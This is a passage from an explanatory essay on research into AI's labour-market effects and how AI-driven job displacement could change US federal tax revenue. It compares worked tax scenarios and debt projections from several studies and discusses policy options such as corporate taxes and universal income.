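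His main precedent is COBOL, an old programming language that many government systems still use. Introductory courses rarely teach it because programmers have considered it obsolete for decades. When 24 million Americans lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep their unemployment benefit systems running. Price proposes that state and federal policymakers maintain a reserve of people with critical skills by training people, preserving knowledge, or running programs that keep existing workers in practice.

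The reserve would serve as insurance, and the argument for it does not require a forecast of which jobs AI will take. The difficulty is the cost, because someone has to choose the occupations and pay people to keep up skills they may seldom use. The COBOL example gives little guidance on how large a reserve should be. AI can also help maintain old code, so losing COBOL skills matters less as long as the AI is available and reliable.

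Some signs suggest that companies are training fewer beginners. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use its Claude models and heard of few layoffs but reduced hiring. Companies that hire fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced workers later. But all 58 companies are Anthropic's customers and were describing their own plans to it, and companies that hire less overall may not be cutting mainly beginners. Price thinks claims of imminent mass unemployment are premature.

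### Machine learning as a research tool

In the Tax Code Analysis Tool, his network of federal tax provisions, Price uses AI rather than studying it. The child tax credit and the earned income tax credit, for example, both rely on the definition of a qualifying child in section 152. An analyst considering a change to that definition can follow the links back to find the provisions it would affect.

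An ordinary text search can find a reference that gives a section number, but it is less useful when two provisions deal with the same concept in different words. Language models help in those cases. Price and colleagues released version 1.0 in March 2026 to replace a version from the previous year, and plan to add more functions.

Under Price's own framework, this task calls for human supervision. A user can check any link the tool displays by reading the two sections, so a false link should do little harm. A missing link is harder to detect and could lead an analyst to overlook some effects of a tax change.

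## What happens to federal revenue if AI replaces workers

Price combined his research on taxes and AI in a study with Suresh that began as a working paper in 2025. RAND published a peer-reviewed version in August 2026. Price and Suresh conclude that labor displacement could greatly reduce federal revenue, and that taxes on AI profits would not make up the loss at current rates. In November 2026, Price, Monique Martineau and Jeffrey Wenger published a brief on the subject for policymakers, *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* Other economists who studied the question that year mostly expect AI to improve federal finances, though by less than its effect on growth would suggest.

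### How much revenue depends on work

Price and Suresh report that individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84 percent of federal revenue in 2024. Price, Martineau and Wenger put the share from labor taxes at about two-thirds. The figures differ because people also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains, business profits and pensions. Payroll taxes, which come almost entirely from earnings, brought in about 35 percent of revenue, and individual income taxes brought in about 49 percent. If labor's share is two-thirds, about 32 of the 49 percentage points from individual income taxes came from work.

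Two-thirds is a better measure of the share of federal revenue at risk than 84 percent. In their summary, Price and Suresh treat all of the 84 percent as coming from labor income, but it includes capital gains tax, which investors would still owe if AI replaced workers. They might even owe more.

The loss also depends on whose jobs disappear. Income tax rates rise with income, and Price's earlier studies found that incomes have become more concentrated at the top. Price, Martineau and Wenger expect the heaviest displacement among highly paid workers such as lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals.

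### One salary in four scenarios

Price and Suresh's scenarios differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs, and in whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or competition pushes prices down to roughly the cost of running the system.

Suppose an analyst earns $150,000 a year and files taxes as a single person. Under 2025 rules, she owes about $25,000 in income tax, and she and her employer together owe about $23,000 in payroll taxes, for a total of about $48,000. Her firm spends about $161,000 a year on her, including its half of the payroll taxes, and makes another $20,000 in profit from her work, on which it pays $4,200 at the 21 percent corporate rate. Then an AI system that costs $11,000 a year to run becomes able to do her job.

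If one company controls the AI, it can charge the firm nearly $161,000, which leaves the company a profit of about $150,000 and a corporate tax bill of $31,500. If the analyst finds another job at the same pay, the government collects that $31,500 on top of the $48,000 in taxes it already received from her work. If she finds no work, its revenue falls by $16,500.

If several companies offer equally good AI, the price falls to about $11,000. The firm's clients can then use the AI themselves, and the firm loses its $20,000 profit. The government loses $4,200 if the analyst finds another job at the same pay and $52,200 if she does not. The clients save $170,000 a year, but the government does not tax those savings.

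| Change in annual revenue | Analyst finds an equally paid job | Analyst stays out of work |
|---|---|---|
| AI at a monopoly price | +$31,500 | −$16,500 |
| AI at cost | −$4,200 | −$52,200 |

The example leaves out the tax that the AI company's shareholders would pay, which would raise revenue, and the analyst's reduced spending, which would lower it. It also leaves out what the clients do with their savings. If they spend the money on other things, that spending creates taxable income and perhaps the analyst's next job.

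Price and Suresh estimate that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double, from 21 percent to about 42 percent, to match the rates on labor. In the example, 32 percent would be enough. A 42 percent rate is closer to the top rate on the highest salaries, which is about 41 percent including Medicare taxes, but it looks too high for the average worker. If labor taxes supply two-thirds of revenue, they take only about 20 percent of all labor income, slightly less than the current corporate rate. The estimate makes sense if AI mainly replaces high earners, or if AI companies use deductions and foreign subsidiaries to pay well under 21 percent.

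### If AI displaces a tenth of the workforce

Price and Suresh apply the framework to a hypothetical economy in which AI displaces all human labor, and to a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. In the transition, labor tax revenue would fall by about a tenth, or $330 billion a year (1.1 percent of GDP). The loss would be larger if the displaced workers earned more than average.

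If workers replaced by AI do not find new jobs, federal revenue falls whether AI is sold at monopoly prices or at cost. Under monopoly pricing, taxes on the monopoly profits replace part of the lost revenue. If AI is sold at cost, there are few such profits to tax, and falling prices can reduce the taxes that other businesses pay. Even if the workers find jobs at similar pay, Price and Suresh compare the fiscal shock to a recession.

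That comparison seems to conflict with the first cell of the table, where revenue rises, but timing probably explains the difference. Under monopoly pricing, an analyst who is out of work for a year costs the government $16,500 in that year, and the gain of $31,500 a year begins only when she is working again. If 10 percent of the labor force, about 17 million people, lost their jobs at about the same time, they would cut their spending, and businesses unrelated to AI would lose sales and lay off workers too. If AI were sold at cost, revenue would recover after the transition, but there would be no AI profits to tax.

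The speed of displacement therefore matters as much as its size. Price, Martineau and Wenger cite an estimate that AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years, or at most about 1 percent a year if spread evenly. At that pace, many of the losses would not involve layoffs. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that when demand for a skill declines gradually, some workers retire and newcomers choose other fields. The comparison with a recession applies to a sudden shock, but is much less convincing if the same displacement is spread over 15 years.

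### How far the labor share would have to fall

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, argues that the threat to the tax base is overstated. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) uses a simple model to ask how far labor's share of national income would have to fall before revenue did. In effect, the model sets

revenue = GDP × (*k* − 17% × (57% − *s*)),

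where *k* is the usual ratio of revenue to GDP, 17 percent is the average tax rate on labor income, 57 percent is labor's share in 2023, and *s* is its new share.

If the labor share stays the same, federal revenue grows from about $4.7 trillion to $4.9 trillion in the first year. Revenue would fall below $4.7 trillion only if the labor share dropped to roughly 52 percent within that year, 47 percent by the second year, or 21 percent by the tenth. The labor share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023.

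The model is harsh in that it adds no tax on the capital income that replaces wages, but the test is lenient. With growth of about 4 percent a year, including inflation, the economy would be roughly 50 percent larger in dollars after ten years. If revenue were still $4.7 trillion, it would have fallen by about a third relative to GDP, while federal salaries, medical prices and pensions would have risen. Much smaller declines would also hurt the budget. At ITIF's own tax rate, a ten-percentage-point fall in the labor share would reduce labor tax revenue by 1.7 percent of GDP.

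The more important assumption is that GDP keeps growing. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes an extreme scenario in which the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In ITIF's formula, that 15-point fall would reduce revenue from about 17 to 14.5 percent of GDP. The economy would have to be about 18 percent larger to make up the difference, which would take little more than a year at the 15 percent annual growth reached in the scenario. AI capable enough to displace so many workers may also produce enough growth to protect revenue. Revenue is most at risk if the job losses come before the growth, or if the gains take the form of lower prices that leave GDP in dollars flat.

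### Faster growth at lower tax rates

In *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, published by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, Iselin and Nunn (2026) project that in a scenario of rapid AI growth, federal revenue in 2030 could be as much as $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, above CBO's baseline. The gain would be roughly twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income, instead of capital's share rising.

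Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) compares the $216 billion with a projected 2030 deficit of $2.2 trillion, about ten times as much. If AI raises growth only slowly, revenue hardly changes.

Axios explains why a shift from wages to capital income would reduce revenue by comparing the top income tax rate of 37 percent with 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. This comparison overstates the gap, because the same profit can be taxed at both lower rates. Together, the two taxes take about 40 cents of a dollar of profit that goes to a shareholder in the top bracket, close to the top rate on wages. Capital's main advantage is that the second tax is often delayed or never paid, because retirement accounts and charitable endowments own many of the shares and other owners can put off selling.

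Iselin and Nunn agree with the RAND researchers on the direction of this effect but differ on what happens to output. Iselin and Nunn apply a lower average tax rate to a larger economy, while in Price and Suresh's monopoly scenarios, most of the profit is money that companies used to pay in wages.

### Why federal debt could fall anyway

Dynan and colleagues look further ahead. They start from CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 30 years, then add four scenarios for AI's effects. The job losses in the table combine higher unemployment and lower labor force participation.

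| Extra productivity growth per year | Job losses | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | −39 points of GDP |
| 0.5 points | None | Top fifth | −49 points |
| 0.5 points | 2% of workers | Top fifth | −49 points |
| 1 point | 6% of workers | Capital owners in the top fifth | −49 points |

Debt still rises in all four scenarios, to between 126 and 136 percent of GDP. In the first, only 2 of the 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. Social Security, for example, raises current retirees' benefits in line with prices, so their benefits fall behind when wages grow quickly. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let this continue for 30 years, and say the improvement may be partly illusory. Their result is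 therefore compatible with a weak outlook for revenue.

The fourth scenario has twice the growth of the second but the same debt, because all the extra income goes to capital, which Dynan and colleagues assume is taxed at 15 percent. In their calculation, income from new investments that earn only an ordinary return is taxed at about 10 percent. Income from existing assets and unusually high profits is taxed at 28 percent, which combines the corporate tax with an effective capital gains rate of 9 percent. Assuming half the income is of each kind gives 19 percent, which they lower to 15 percent to allow for evasion. Households in the top fifth pay an average of 25.9 percent on all their income. If the extra capital income were taxed at that rate, debt would end up 94 points below the baseline and lower than it is today.

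The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* concludes from this that how the government taxes capital matters more than whether it taxes AI. It also links the largest fall in debt to job losses, which is less convincing because the second scenario produces the same fall without any job losses.

The derivation also shows why Price's question about pricing matters. Monopoly profits are unusually high, and this scheme taxes such profits at 28 percent, slightly above the top fifth's average rate. AI sold at cost earns at most an ordinary return, taxed at about 10 percent, so competition would benefit consumers but bring in less federal revenue. On these figures, monopoly pricing would leave a much smaller revenue gap than Price and Suresh suggest, provided that AI companies pay the full corporate rate.

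Both job-loss scenarios assume that output does not fall. In the third, the remaining workers make up the lost work, and in the fourth, extra investment does. Dynan and colleagues also leave out the change in tax when a displaced worker's former pay becomes capital income, reasoning that the effect might be small because displaced workers may be mostly low-paid. Price and Suresh study this effect and expect AI to replace many high earners. Much of the disagreement about revenue comes from this difference.

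### Whether displaced workers find comparable jobs

ITIF bases its argument on history, in which workers displaced by automation have usually moved into other occupations. But the research that Dynan and colleagues review finds that people who lose their jobs often earn less for years afterward, and one study they cite found larger long-term losses when technology was the cause. Ten years after telephone companies installed mechanical switches, former operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or no longer working.

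Because income tax is progressive, tax revenue falls by a larger percentage than pay. If the analyst in the example took a job paying $75,000, half her previous salary, her labor taxes would fall 60 percent, from $48,000 to about $19,000. The government would roughly break even under monopoly pricing but would lose about $33,000 a year if AI were sold at cost.

The tax base, however, does not depend on whether the same people return to work. Places that lost manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained employment later, but almost entirely because other people took the new jobs. Such a recovery can restore some of the revenue without helping the displaced workers. The high earners whose taxes matter most may also be relatively adaptable. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that workers more exposed to AI tend to be better able to change occupations, although millions,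 many in clerical jobs, would struggle.

Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that with rapid productivity growth and full employment, debt would be about 100 percent of GDP in 2035. If many people left the labor force and received $5,500 a year in support, debt would be about 108 percent of GDP.

AI has so far shown little sign of causing a shock on the scale Price and Suresh consider. The Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, finds no evidence of massive disruption and only a weak case that AI is the main reason for slow hiring into entry-level office jobs. These findings don't show how well workers would cope with a larger shock. Chinese imports eliminated 1.5 million to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, compared with the 17 million workers in the 10 percent scenario.

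### What to do about taxes and incomes

Price and Suresh's first recommendation is to make the tax code less dependent on labor. They would raise more from corporate and excise taxes and stop companies from avoiding tax by moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries. Corporate tax raises the most if AI companies have monopoly profits. If AI is sold at cost, there is little profit to tax, and taxes on what people buy become more useful. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) also expect the main tax burden to move away from labor, but they would distinguish between AI services that people consume and AI that businesses use as productive capital.

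ITIF objects that higher taxes on capital would discourage investment in AI and research, and would weaken American companies against Chinese competitors. This is a serious drawback if protecting revenue depends on growth. The objection applies less to a tax on monopoly profits, since a company that earns far more than it needs to justify an investment will usually still invest despite the tax.

Price, Martineau and Wenger also want tax changes that raise the demand for workers, and they searched a map of the tax code for provisions to adjust. This aim can conflict with maintaining federal revenue. Abolishing payroll taxes would make employing people roughly 15 percent cheaper, as Dynan and colleagues note, but the government would have to replace about a third of its revenue.

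If cheap AI causes deflation, falling prices would shrink tax receipts, but the government would still owe the same number of dollars on its existing debt. Price and Suresh would use monetary or fiscal policy to steady total spending in dollars, but they advise caution because borrowing to pay for a stimulus would add to that debt.

They also recommend planning a universal income or other transfers in case labor income falls sharply. Paying $12,000 a year to each of about 265 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly as much as all labor taxes now bring in, and the government would need the money just as those taxes were shrinking. Universal income also might not be the public's first choice. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, when asked about a world where machines did most paid work, 39 percent preferred a guaranteed public job and 31 percent preferred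 a monthly payment to everyone.

Price and Suresh suggest that policymakers consider regulation, special taxes or nationalization if a few companies end up with very large profits. Dynan and colleagues discuss milder forms of public ownership, such as a government investment fund or shares held in individual accounts. These would give the public a claim on AI profits without the government running the companies, but they too would pay little if competition kept those profits low.

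The Tax Foundation advises against designing taxes for the most extreme outcomes and favors reforms that make sense whatever AI does. Closing the foreign-subsidiary loophole could meet that standard, because the loophole already costs the government money. Nationalization and a universal income are much harder to justify before there is clear evidence of the profits or job losses they are meant to address.
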